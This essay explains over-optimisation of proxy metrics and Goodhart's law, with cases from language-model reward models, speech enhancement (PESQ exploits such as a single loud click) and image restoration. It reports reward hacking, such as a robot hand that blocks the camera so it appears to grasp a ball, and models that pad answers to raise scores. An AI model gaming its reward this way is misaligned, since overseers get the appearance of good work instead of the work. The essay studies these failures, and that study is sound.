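# Over-optimisation of learned proxy metrics, and whether grounding them in human judgement helps

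## Proxy metrics, human grounding and over-optimisation

A proxy metric is a computable score that engineers use in place of their intended goal, such as quality as people judge it on careful inspection. For example, a developer of noise-removal software for telephone calls wants speech to sound clear to the listener. The software has no access to the listener's judgement, so the developer picks a score that usually rises with clarity and adjusts the software to raise it. Developers of translation systems, image generators and chat models do much the same. A proxy is *learned* if its makers fitted it to data instead of writing the formula by hand.

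Developers use proxy metrics mainly because human judgements are expensive. Training takes many small steps, each of which needs scores for new outputs, and people cannot listen or read that fast. Their judgements are also noisy, so measuring a small difference takes many of them. Because of the expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large model, which they called the gold reward model. Programmers also cannot simply write the goal as code, because properties like truthfulness and safety are hard to define with a simple algorithm, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Language model developers therefore usually train a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to score outputs, and use its scores as the training target for another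 model.

Over-optimisation means raising a proxy metric past the point where the intended goal stops improving or gets worse. Optimisation pressure can be measured by the number of samples searched, the number of training steps, or the distance from the starting model. As it increases, the proxy keeps rising, while the intended goal rises for a while, peaks, and then falls. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book on training language models, sketches this pattern as a curve that recurs in the field. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite experiments in which both scores rose together until the true score suddenly collapsed and the proxy kept rising.

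The proxy's curve does not show when performance on the goal peaks. Training looks healthy from beginning to end to an engineer who watches only the proxy, so they need a separate measure of the goal to know when to stop. Researchers also use the term "reward hacking", which means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the proxy instead of doing better work.

### How it differs from overfitting

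A model overfits when it memorises its training examples and then does worse on new ones. The metric stays the same and only the data change, so the standard check is to keep some examples out of training and score the model on those.

A model can pass that check and still be over-optimised. In Lambert's account, the model does get better at the proxy, on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, and the problem is the metric. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to long, confident answers. A chat model trained against it will write such answers even to questions that weren't in its training data, and the reward model will score those highly too. Testing on more held-out questions wouldn't reveal the problem, so someone has to judge the answers by a standard other than the proxy.

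The boundary between overfitting and over-optimisation is not sharp. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of over-optimisation, since a score on a finite set of examples is itself a proxy for general performance. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) takes the same view. A learned proxy can also overfit its own training data, and a system trained against it can then exploit the resulting errors. Lambert lists this among several sources of error and considers it an open question which of them cause which failures.

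### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The general principle comes from monetary policy, where the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, restated this in terms of measures and targets. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its now common wording in *‘Improving ratings’*, her 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

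That slogan does not explain how a measure goes bad. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting for a high proxy also selects for a large positive error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian reasoning tells the selector how much to discount a high score. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that nobody can avoid it. I see no real conflict between these claims, because a uniform discount corrects the forecast without changing the ranking. The team would expect less of the tallest player but still draft him.

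*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model gives longer answers higher scores without limit. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where extra words no longer help. They report very long answers in other experiments, even where a short one would have been better.

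*Causal* Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other. Answer length is again an example. Good answers may be long only because they are informative, and information takes up space. If so, padding an answer of any length makes it longer but no more informative.

*Adversarial* Goodhart needs a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

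Not all of these mechanisms make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues prove that if true quality follows a normal distribution and the proxy adds independent normal noise, expected true quality always rises with the proxy, though by less than the proxy does. A decline therefore requires a different error distribution or a mechanism other than this simple form of regressional Goodhart. They attribute the declines in their own reward-model experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart, but this is an interpretation of the curves that they did not test separately. They thought the models of 2022 were not capable of adversarial effects, and warned that their measured curves might not hold for more capable models.

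### A worked example: best-of-n

The simplest way to optimise a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. A developer draws n outputs from a model, scores each with the proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n applies more optimisation pressure.

Suppose each output has a true quality V and a proxy score V + E, where E is the proxy's error. V and E are independent and standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Three steps give the expected quality of the output that the developer keeps.

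1. The proxy score has variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. Write m for the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. The winning proxy score is then √2 × m on average.
2. V supplies half the variance of the proxy, so an output with proxy score p has an expected true quality of p/2.
3. The winner's expected true quality is therefore √2 × m / 2, or m/√2. That comes to 1.09, 1.77 and 2.29.

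On average, half of the proxy's gain is a real improvement in quality and the other half is chance error. Expected quality never falls, but it rises more slowly as samples are added, and the last 900 samples add only about half a unit.

Now add a rare flaw. One output in 1,000 has a defect that always wins on the proxy, and the true quality of such an output is −3. The developer gets the best ordinary output only if none of the n draws has the flaw, which happens with probability 0.999ⁿ. In every other case the flawed output wins. Expected true quality becomes

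0.999ⁿ × m/√2 − 3 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

At n = 10 this is 0.990 × 1.09 − 3 × 0.010, or about 1.05. At n = 100 it is 0.905 × 1.77 − 3 × 0.095, or about 1.32. At n = 1,000 it is 0.368 × 2.29 − 3 × 0.632, or about −1.05.

| n | Expected V without the flaw | Chance that no draw has the flaw | Expected V with the flaw | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 99.0% | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 90.5% | 1.32 | 3.6 |
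| 1,000 | 2.29 | 36.8% | −1.05 | 5.9 |

The peak is near n = 60, at about 1.37. Somewhere past n = 500, the developer would do better to take the first output than to search, even though the proxy score rises throughout.

An ordinary validation study would probably miss the problem. If people rated 200 outputs drawn at random, the chance that at least one had the flaw would be only 18%. On the rest, the proxy would look respectable, correlating at about 0.71 with true quality. Search exposes the flaw, and a more directed search than best-of-n can find flawed outputs faster. Researchers who deliberately look for such outputs call them adversarial inputs, meaning inputs that a metric scores very differently from how people judge them.

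A single flaw at exactly −3 is artificial, but the lesson does not depend on it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* studies the same sum of goal and error with other distributions. Normally distributed error produces only a very weak effect. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that very large errors are more common than very large goal values, the proxy and the goal correlate negatively among the highest-scoring outputs.

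The last column of the table gives the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a measure of optimisation pressure that also works for training, where there is no n. It measures how far a model's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the new model, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the starting model's. It is zero if the models are identical. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, whatever the proxy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

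Developers also use KL divergence to limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. In the standard recipe that Wang and colleagues set out, training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to that point. However, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare methods, because they found that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) covers far more KL distance than best-of-n for a comparable effect. They add that a very small, well-targeted change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while increasing KL divergence only slightly.

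### Whether a proxy can be safe under any optimisation

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy can be optimised to any degree without making the true goal worse. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions and a reward function assigns each policy an expected return. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. Otherwise the two are *unhackable*, and raising the expected return under one never lowers it under the other.

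They illustrate the idea with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. As long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, this proxy is unhackable, because a higher proxy score means at least one more counted room is clean, which is enough to offset a dirty kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a clean attic a score of 1 and a clean bedroom and kitchen together a score of 0, while the owner values the first outcome at 1 and the second at 2.

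If the robot can act at random, with fixed probabilities, even the better proxy can give worse behaviour a higher score. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while one that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

The failure is general. Skalse and colleagues report in their abstract that, over all stochastic policies (those that may randomise in this way), two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Their full theorem allows one more exception, in which the two functions rank all policies identically, but then the proxy is as good as the goal for choosing between policies.

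The proof uses the linearity of expected return, which is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Policies can therefore be treated as points in a space, and each reward function as a direction in which return increases. Unless the proxy and the true reward share the same direction, some small change to the policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Such a change is still possible when only policies with near-maximal proxy return are allowed.

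This result does not rule out useful proxies, for three reasons. First, it requires a continuous range of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set containing policies that behave differently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) obtains a guarantee of this type by comparing just two policies, the trained one and a reference.

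More importantly, a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked in training. The theorem proves that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will ever move from one to the other. The definition is also strict, as its inventors acknowledge. It counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value as evidence of hackability, even if training would never produce that policy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change in the process. The theorem therefore rules out a proxy that differs from the goal but is safe under unlimited search. Experiments are needed to determine how much search a given proxy can withstand.

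### Three ways of grounding a metric in people

If the proxy differs from what people want, an obvious response is to base the metric on human judgement. This human grounding can take three forms.

Engineers can model the metric on the human senses, so that it penalises obvious distortions much more than ones nobody could hear or see. Speech enhancement, image restoration, video compression and holographic displays mainly use such metrics, although some image and video metrics also contain parameters fitted to viewers' ratings. Many of these metrics are full-reference, meaning they compare an output with a known original, while no-reference metrics score the output alone.

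Engineers can instead fit the metric to human ratings or choices collected in listening or viewing tests. In a mean opinion score test, people rate each sample, usually from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the experimenter averages the ratings. In a forced-choice test, each person must pick the better of two samples. The Bradley–Terry model converts these choices into scores by assuming that people prefer A to B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the samples' scores. Equal scores mean an even split, and if A's score is 1 higher than B's, about 73% of people choose A. Wang and colleagues describe using this model as the standard way to train a reward model. Learned translation metrics, reward models for language models and preference scores for image generators all depend on human ratings or choices.

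Lastly, people can judge the outputs directly. In most of these fields, researchers use these judgements to check the proxy, but developers of chat models have also used their users' approval as the training target.

Gao and colleagues identify a source of over-optimisation that their experiments could not capture, the mismatch between the labels people give and what those people actually want. Their example is a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback to grasp a ball but learned only to appear to grasp it. Skalse and colleagues describe the hand as placing itself between the camera and the ball.

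## Speech enhancement trained to raise the PESQ score

Speech enhancement software removes noise from speech. Its developers most often measure quality with PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), a full-reference metric built by hand on a model of hearing to predict the mean opinion score that listeners would give a recording. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) standardised PESQ in 2001 for testing telephone networks and the codecs that compress calls. In 2011 the ITU replaced it with POLQA (Perceptual Objective Listening Quality Analysis), a similar metric better suited to modern networks, and the ITU has since withdrawn the PESQ standard. Enhancement researchers still use PESQ as their main benchmark, partly because free, fast code is available.

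### How PESQ works, and how to train on it

PESQ compares a degraded recording with the clean original in four steps.

1. It lines the two recordings up in time and brings them to the same level, so that a short delay or a change of volume does not count as damage.
2. It applies an auditory transform, which divides both recordings into short frames and frequency bands and estimates how loud each part would sound to a listener.
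3. It takes the differences between the two transformed recordings, which engineers call disturbances, and adds them up over frequency and time.
4. It maps the total onto the 1-to-5 opinion scale.

A neural network learns from gradients, which measure how the score would change if each parameter changed slightly. Some operations in the original PESQ code have no usable gradient, and developers work around this in two main ways.

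One way to train on PESQ is to rewrite it in a differentiable form. The software package torch-pesq does this by leaving out the time alignment and simplifying the level alignment. Its developers reported poor results from training on this version alone and advised adding a second target, the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio (SI-SDR). SI-SDR compares the power of the speech in the output with the power of everything else, in decibels, so an increase of 10 dB means the ratio is ten times larger.

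The other way is to train a second network to predict PESQ scores, as Fu, Liao and colleagues (2019) did in *MetricGAN*. The second network learns from pairs of clean and enhanced recordings with their real PESQ scores. The enhancement network then learns to raise the predicted score. The second network is therefore a learned proxy for PESQ, which is itself a proxy for listeners' judgements.

A network trained to imitate PESQ soon becomes inaccurate if it isn't updated as the enhancer changes. *Boosting Objective Scores of a Speech Enhancement Model by MetricGAN Post-processing* (2020) describes an earlier imitator, Quality-Net, whose gradients were accurate for only the first few learning iterations, after which its predicted score rose while the true PESQ score fell. MetricGAN therefore updates the two networks in turn, so the imitator keeps learning from the enhancer's latest outputs.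 In *MetricGAN+*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) also added noisy speech to the imitator's training data. These updates are practical because a computer can calculate the true PESQ score for every new output. They keep the imitator's predictions close to PESQ, but don't bring PESQ closer to listeners' judgements.

### The PESQetarian

In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained one network design on several targets to see how wide that gap could become. They used VoiceBank-DEMAND, a standard collection of English sentences mixed with noise. One version minimised the squared difference between its output and the clean waveform, a target that includes no model of hearing. Another, the PESQetarian, maximised only the differentiable form of PESQ.

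| | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR (dB) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 | 8.3% |
| Squared-error version | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 | 7.6% |
| PESQetarian | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 | 8.5% |

The output's PESQ score of 3.82 would have counted as state of the art. On POLQA, PESQ's successor, the same output scored far below the unprocessed noisy speech, although only 56% of the files could be scored because POLQA needs about three seconds of active speech. The signal-to-distortion ratio was −19.8 dB, which means the distortion had about 95 times the power of the speech. The word error rate (the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong) hardly changed, so the words were still recognisable and the damage was to how they sounded.

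Ten audio experts rated ten test sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated the PESQetarian lowest, below the noisy input, and the squared-error version highest of the trained models. The PESQetarian had added high-pitched artefacts, which hardly lowered its PESQ score. I would class this as extremal Goodhart, because PESQ's designers did not develop it to judge enhancement networks, and training had produced sounds for which the link between score and quality no longer held.

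A third version, trained to raise PESQ while making the distortion as large as possible, put a very loud click at the start of each recording. To test the click by itself, the researchers replaced the first audio sample of each noisy recording with the value 666 and left the rest unchanged. This raised the average PESQ score from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

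The cause is PESQ's level alignment, which estimates a recording's level from the sum of its squared samples. A single huge sample dominates that sum, and the wrong level makes PESQ badly underestimate the disturbance. The click itself adds nothing to the disturbance, because PESQ multiplies each frame by a window function that is zero at the first sample. Replacing the sum with a percentile made torch-pesq almost immune to the click, and the repaired score still correlated at 0.973 with real PESQ. The PESQetarian's artefacts exploit some other flaw, so this repair does not remove them.

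The problem also occurs without a neural network. De Oliveira and colleagues took six noisy recordings and adjusted the audio samples directly over 25,000 steps. PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73 and parts of the noise became louder. In some recordings, even the real PESQ score eventually began to fall while the score from the differentiable copy kept improving, because the search had begun to exploit small differences between the two.

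### PESQ as one part of the training target

The PESQetarian is an extreme case by design. Developers normally give PESQ a small weight alongside other targets, which might be enough to limit the effect of its flaws. De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026) tested this on two existing systems in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*

The first is a diffusion-based model, which turns noisy speech into clean speech through a series of small changes. It uses the differentiable form of PESQ, and the researchers compared three versions that give PESQ different weights. The metrics below come from the VoiceBank-DEMAND test set, which matches the training data.

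| Weight on PESQ | PESQ | SI-SDR (dB) | POLQA | Listeners' preference (Bradley–Terry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 19.43 | 4.32 | 0.534 |
| Medium | 3.56 | 13.21 | 4.40 | 0.371 |
| High | 3.73 | 7.70 | 4.22 | 0.095 |

As the weight increases, PESQ rises and the distortion grows about fifteenfold relative to the speech. At the high weight, the SI-SDR is slightly lower than the noisy input's 8.44 dB. Image restoration shows the same trade-off between a perceptual score and fidelity to the original. However, a low SI-SDR does not prove that the result sounds bad, because SI-SDR does not account for human hearing. POLQA, which does account for it, is highest at the medium weight.

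In a blind test, twelve audio experts sat in a soundproof booth and picked the better of two recordings. The Bradley–Terry values in the table, here scaled to add up to 1, imply that the experts would prefer the version trained without PESQ to the medium-weight version about 59% of the time (0.534 out of 0.534 + 0.371) and to the high-weight version about 85% of the time.

The researchers also used a second test set, EARS-WHAM, which is harder and does not match the training data. The PESQ gains carried over to this set, with scores of 1.85, 2.26 and 2.32, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed a problem. Yet the experts preferred the version trained without PESQ most clearly on these recordings. On the matched set, they had rated that version about the same as the one with the medium PESQ weight.

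The second system, SEMamba, uses a MetricGAN-style imitator. On matched data the imitator made little difference: PESQ was 3.42 with it and 3.35 without, and the experts chose the two versions almost equally often. On EARS-WHAM the version trained with the imitator did worse on most metrics, including PESQ (2.16 against 2.21). This is partly an ordinary failure to generalise. The imitator was trained only on VoiceBank-DEMAND, and its predictions were about 0.1 below real PESQ there but about 0.4 below it on EARS-WHAM. Across both sets the experts preferred the version without the imitator (p = .030), but this evidence against the imitator is weaker than the diffusion model's evidence against a high PESQ weight.

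Papers on speech enhancement often report three other scores alongside PESQ: CSIG, CBAK and COVL. These predict how listeners would rate the speech, the background noise and the overall quality, and their makers fitted them to real ratings by linear regression. PESQ is an input to all three, so gains in them largely repeat a gain in PESQ. De Oliveira and colleagues calculated that PESQ accounts for 59% of the variance of CSIG, 69% of CBAK and 91% of COVL. The shares depend on the recordings, which here included the output of models trained on PESQ. COVL was 3.53 for the version of the diffusion model that the experts liked best and 4.33 for the one they liked least.

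### Predictors fitted to listeners' ratings

PESQ relies on a hand-built model of hearing. An obvious alternative is a network trained on listeners' ratings, and DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS and SCOREQ are widely used examples. They are no-reference metrics, so developers can apply them to real noisy recordings that have no clean original. As training targets, they have not proved reliably better than PESQ. Some have seriously damaged speech quality and others have done little damage, but none has clearly improved quality by itself in the listening tests below.

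*Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task* (Leglaive, Fraticelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 CHiME-7 challenge, in which a University of Sheffield team trained its system against a network that imitated DNSMOS. The system scored 3.56 on DNSMOS, compared with 3.07 for the next team and 2.84 for the unprocessed recordings. But 32 listeners rated it below the other three systems and the unprocessed recordings. PESQ, computed on similar recordings with known originals, ranked the systems in the same order as the listeners. DNSMOS also gave pure white noise an overall score of 2.22. The winning system also used a network that imitated PESQ or DNSMOS, as part of a longer training procedure, so training against an imitator does not always lead to poor ratings.

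To look for the cause, Close, Hain and Goetze (2024), members of the Sheffield team, built a predictor whose scores correlated at 0.91 with human ratings on average over three test sets, as reported in *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks*. As they gave the predictor more weight in training, the enhancer began to add a short speech-like sound to the silence at the start of recordings, probably because the predictor had learned to score such sounds highly. When the predictor was the only target, the output no longer resembled the input. The predictor scored this output at 0.88, against 0.67 for clean speech, while PESQ fell to 1.43, below the noisy input's score.

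PESQ detected the failure because it compares the output with the original, which lacks the added sound, and because nobody had trained this system to raise its PESQ score. Sixteen listeners gave an average overall rating of 4.42 to the version trained without the predictor, 4.25 to the version with a 10% weight on it and 3.63 to the version with a 50% weight, compared with 3.67 for the noisy input. The version with a 90% weight got 3.94, higher than the 50% version, but listeners heard only three files per setting.

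In *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a speech enhancement model on these predictors. They had 21 people compare versions of the model and converted the choices into Elo ratings, where a higher number means that people preferred the version more often. The original model scored 1476. Training on DNSMOS lowered the rating to 1335, while training on UTMOS left it about the same, at 1494. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that UTMOS is harder to exploit because it was trained on human ratings, but so was DNSMOS, so that cannot be the whole explanation. The test was also small, and training on word error rate alone produced a higher rating (1541) than training on either predictor.

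*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on a text-to-speech model. The Elo ratings from 30 people have margins of about ±100.

| Training target | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2098 |
| SCOREQ | 1675 |
| UTMOSv2 | 1915 |
| Network that estimates PESQ | 2008 |
| DNSMOS | 2010 |
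| Distill-MOS | 2115 |

Only the fall under SCOREQ is clearly larger than the margins. The speech from the model trained with SCOREQ degenerated into padding, even with a KL penalty. Yet SCOREQ had matched human preferences better than the other predictors on a collection of older, flawed synthetic speech, where it picked the preferred clip 91% of the time. On clips from four clean commercial systems, it did no better than chance. Asonitis and colleagues conclude that these predictors mostly detect defects and are of little use for predicting preference once the defects are gone.

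This table also comes closest to directly comparing PESQ with the fitted predictors. The PESQ estimate falls in the middle of them. But the estimate comes from a neural network that works without a clean original, so its result may not apply to PESQ's own formula.

Fitted predictors also differ greatly in how easily they can be exploited. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) trained a network to make small changes to speech that would raise a predictor's score. They counted a change as successful if the score rose by more than 0.3 points and at least one independent measure got worse. The network succeeded on 90% of recordings against NISQA, 21% against a predictor called SSL-MOS, 14% against DNSMOS and 6% against UTMOS. They ran no listening test, and the changes that raised SSL-MOS were mild according to two other predictors.

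They also trained an enhancer to raise SSL-MOS. The SSL-MOS score rose by 0.26, while PESQ fell by 0.23 and SI-SDR by 6.1 dB. NISQA and UTMOS both rose, so a second fitted predictor would not necessarily have exposed the problem. After SSL-MOS was retrained on the successful attacks, PESQ fell by only 0.03, but SI-SDR still fell by 5.8 dB. Retraining on random changes worked just as well. Both kinds of retraining made SSL-MOS agree less with people's ratings on unfamiliar data. The average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.64 after retraining on the attacks and to 0.70 after retraining on the random changes.

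### Training on several predictors at once

Combining targets has worked better than any single predictor. In Berdoz and colleagues' test, the sum of DNSMOS, UTMOS and word accuracy came first with a score of 1571, and people preferred it to the starting model in 71% of direct comparisons. Asonitis and colleagues combined Distill-MOS, UTMOSv2 and word error rate and scored 2125, level with their starting model, so the combination prevented harm but brought no clear gain. Word errors probably matter a great deal in both combinations, because padding or garbled speech raises them immediately.

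Combining only predictors offers less protection. In *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026) took finished recordings from seven enhancement systems in a 2026 contest and added to each a faint signal optimised to raise the average of DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS and SCOREQ. All four scores rose for every system. At the stronger of two settings, one system gained 1.99 points on NISQA and 0.71 on DNSMOS. Distill-MOS, a predictor left out of the average, changed by no more than 0.03 for any system.

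Eleven listeners heard no improvement in that system's altered recordings, rating them 1.2 points lower than the unaltered ones on a 100-point scale. That difference is well within chance, although the same test detected an 8.5-point gap between two real systems. Quality probably held steady because the method also penalised large departures from the original recording. The scores alone would still have lifted the contest's baseline system from 13th place to 6th, high enough to enter the listening test, which took the top six. Ochiai and colleagues advise organisers to keep their ranking predictors secret and to base final decisions on listening tests.

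## Image restoration trained on models of perceived quality

Image restoration software is designed to rebuild a good picture from a damaged one, for example by removing noise or blur, or by enlarging a small image. To train it, developers usually take a clean photograph, damage it, and adjust a network until its output is as close as possible to the original. A full-reference metric measures how close the two are, so the choice of metric determines what the network learns.

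For decades the standard metric was mean squared error, the average squared difference between the pixels of the restored image and the original. It agrees poorly with people's judgements. For example, blurring makes a photograph look bad to a viewer but changes the squared error very little. Researchers have since designed many metrics to match human vision better. The speech experiments tested only a few targets at a time, but in image restoration one team trained networks on 11 metrics under the same conditions and asked people to judge the results.

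### How four of the metrics work

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average absolute difference between pixel values. It includes no model of vision and was not fitted to human judgements.

MS-SSIM (multi-scale structural similarity) is a hand-built metric based on the assumption that human vision is specialised for picking out the structure of a scene (Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik, 2003, *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*). It compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small regions in two images, where structure means how closely the patterns of light and dark correlate. If the mean brightnesses are a and b, the brightness comparison is 2ab/(a² + b²), with a small constant added to the top and bottom to avoid dividing by zero. It equals 1 when a and b match and 0.8 when one is twice the other. The metric then shrinks both images several times and repeats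 the contrast and structure comparisons at each size, which allows for different viewing distances. Its designers used viewing tests only to set the weight given to each size.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) relies on a neural network built for another purpose. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) calculated it from several networks in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. The version used below is based on VGG, which recognises objects in photographs. Each VGG filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each point of the image. LPIPS turns these maps into a distance in four steps.

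1. It runs both images through VGG and takes the feature maps from five layers.
2. At each point, it rescales the responses so that only their relative sizes count.
3. It subtracts one image's responses from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight for that filter, and squares the result.
4. It averages over all the points in a layer, then adds up the filters and layers.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues fitted the 1,472 weights, one per filter, to forced choices in which people saw a small patch of an image and picked the closer of two distorted versions. They collected 484,000 of these choices and used about 300,000 for fitting. They left VGG itself unchanged. Another version, in which training adjusted the whole network, matched people's choices better on the artificial distortions in the data but less well on the output of real image-processing software.

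DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity) also uses VGG. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed it to tolerate changes of texture. Two photographs of the same lawn look alike even if no blade of grass is in the same place, but most metrics treat them as very different. For each feature map, DISTS makes two comparisons:

- The texture term compares the average response over the whole image, with the same ratio that MS-SSIM uses for brightness. It ignores where the blades of grass are.
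- The structure term is (2 × covariance)/(sum of the two variances), again with small constants. It measures whether the responses rise and fall in the same places.

The distance is 1 minus a weighted sum of all these terms, so identical images have a distance of 0. The designers fitted the weights to people's ratings of about 10,000 distorted images, while keeping the distance between two patches of the same texture small. They added the image's own pixels as extra feature maps, so that every part of the image would have some effect on the DISTS distance.

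### Recovering a known image

In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2021) first tested 17 metrics on a task with a known answer. They started with either random noise or a compressed copy of a photograph, then adjusted its pixels to reduce its distance from the original photograph, as measured by one metric at a time. The original has the best possible score, so a perfect search would end there.

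The scores improved greatly for all 17 metrics. With MS-SSIM, DISTS and a few others, the search did recover the photograph. With many of the rest, the final image looked worse than the starting one. DeepIQA and PieAPP, two networks that their makers had fitted to human judgements, both spoiled the compressed photograph in this way. PieAPP is a good predictor of ratings. On TID2013, a standard collection of 3,000 distorted images, its rank correlation with viewers' ratings is 0.88, well above that of MS-SSIM. (A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

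Ding and colleagues trace these failures to information that the metrics discard. Most metrics convert each image into another representation, such as a map of its edges, and then compare the representations. If the conversion is *injective*, different images always have different representations, so only the original gets a perfect score. Other conversions give many images the same representation as the original, so all of them get a perfect score, including bad ones. Ding and colleagues call these conversions *surjective*, but that word has a different meaning in mathematics, and "many-to-one" is more exact.

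For example, a metric that compares only the differences between neighbouring pixels cannot distinguish a row with brightnesses of 10, 20 and 30 from a brighter row with 110, 120 and 130, because the differences in both rows are 10 and 10. GMSD, one of the 17 metrics, has this weakness because it compares only gradients (changes in brightness). It also measures how much the damage varies across the image instead of how much damage there is, so severe damage that is the same everywhere gets a perfect score.

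A metric can safely discard details that viewers would not notice, such as the exact position of each blade of grass. The failed metrics discarded details that people do notice.

An injective metric can still be a poor training target. Only the original image gets a perfect score, but a search may get stuck before reaching it. More importantly, a restoration network usually cannot recover the original, because the damage has destroyed some of the information. The result then depends on how the metric ranks imperfect images, which injectivity does not constrain. For example, MAE is injective, but training with it tends to produce blur.

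### Forty-four networks judged by people

Ding and colleagues dropped seven of the metrics because they had done badly or resembled others, and added MAE. They trained a network on each of the 11 metrics for each of four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging an image by a factor of four, and compressing an image to about 0.25 bits per pixel (an uncompressed colour image normally takes 24). They trained all 44 networks on MAE first and then on their own metric.

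In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a metric scored better on that metric than the ten other networks for the same task, and in the remaining case it came second. So if people disliked an output, the likely cause was the metric rather than a failure to optimise it.

Twenty-five people aged 18 to 22 compared the results on 20 photographs. They saw two restored versions, one on each side of the original, and picked the better one, with unlimited time and the option to zoom in. At least five people judged each of the 4,400 pairs. The first column of figures below gives each metric's rank correlation with viewers' ratings on TID2013. The last four give Bradley–Terry scores, in which only the differences matter.

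| Training metric | Agreement with ratings | Noise removal | Blur removal | Enlargement | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.89 | −0.44 | −1.73 | −1.81 | −2.00 |
| FSIM | 0.85 | −0.58 | −1.54 | −0.70 | −0.37 |
| DISTS | 0.83 | 0.39 | 3.23 | 2.50 | 2.61 |
| GMSD | 0.82 | −2.04 | −2.75 | −1.85 | −2.06 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 1.58 |
| NLPD | 0.81 | 0.37 | −0.94 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
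| MAD | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| CW-SSIM | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −2.04 | −4.26 |
| LPIPS | 0.67 | 0.45 | 3.10 | 1.88 | 2.35 |
| VIF | 0.65 | −0.51 | −0.79 | −1.37 | −1.64 |
| MAE | not given | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.53 |

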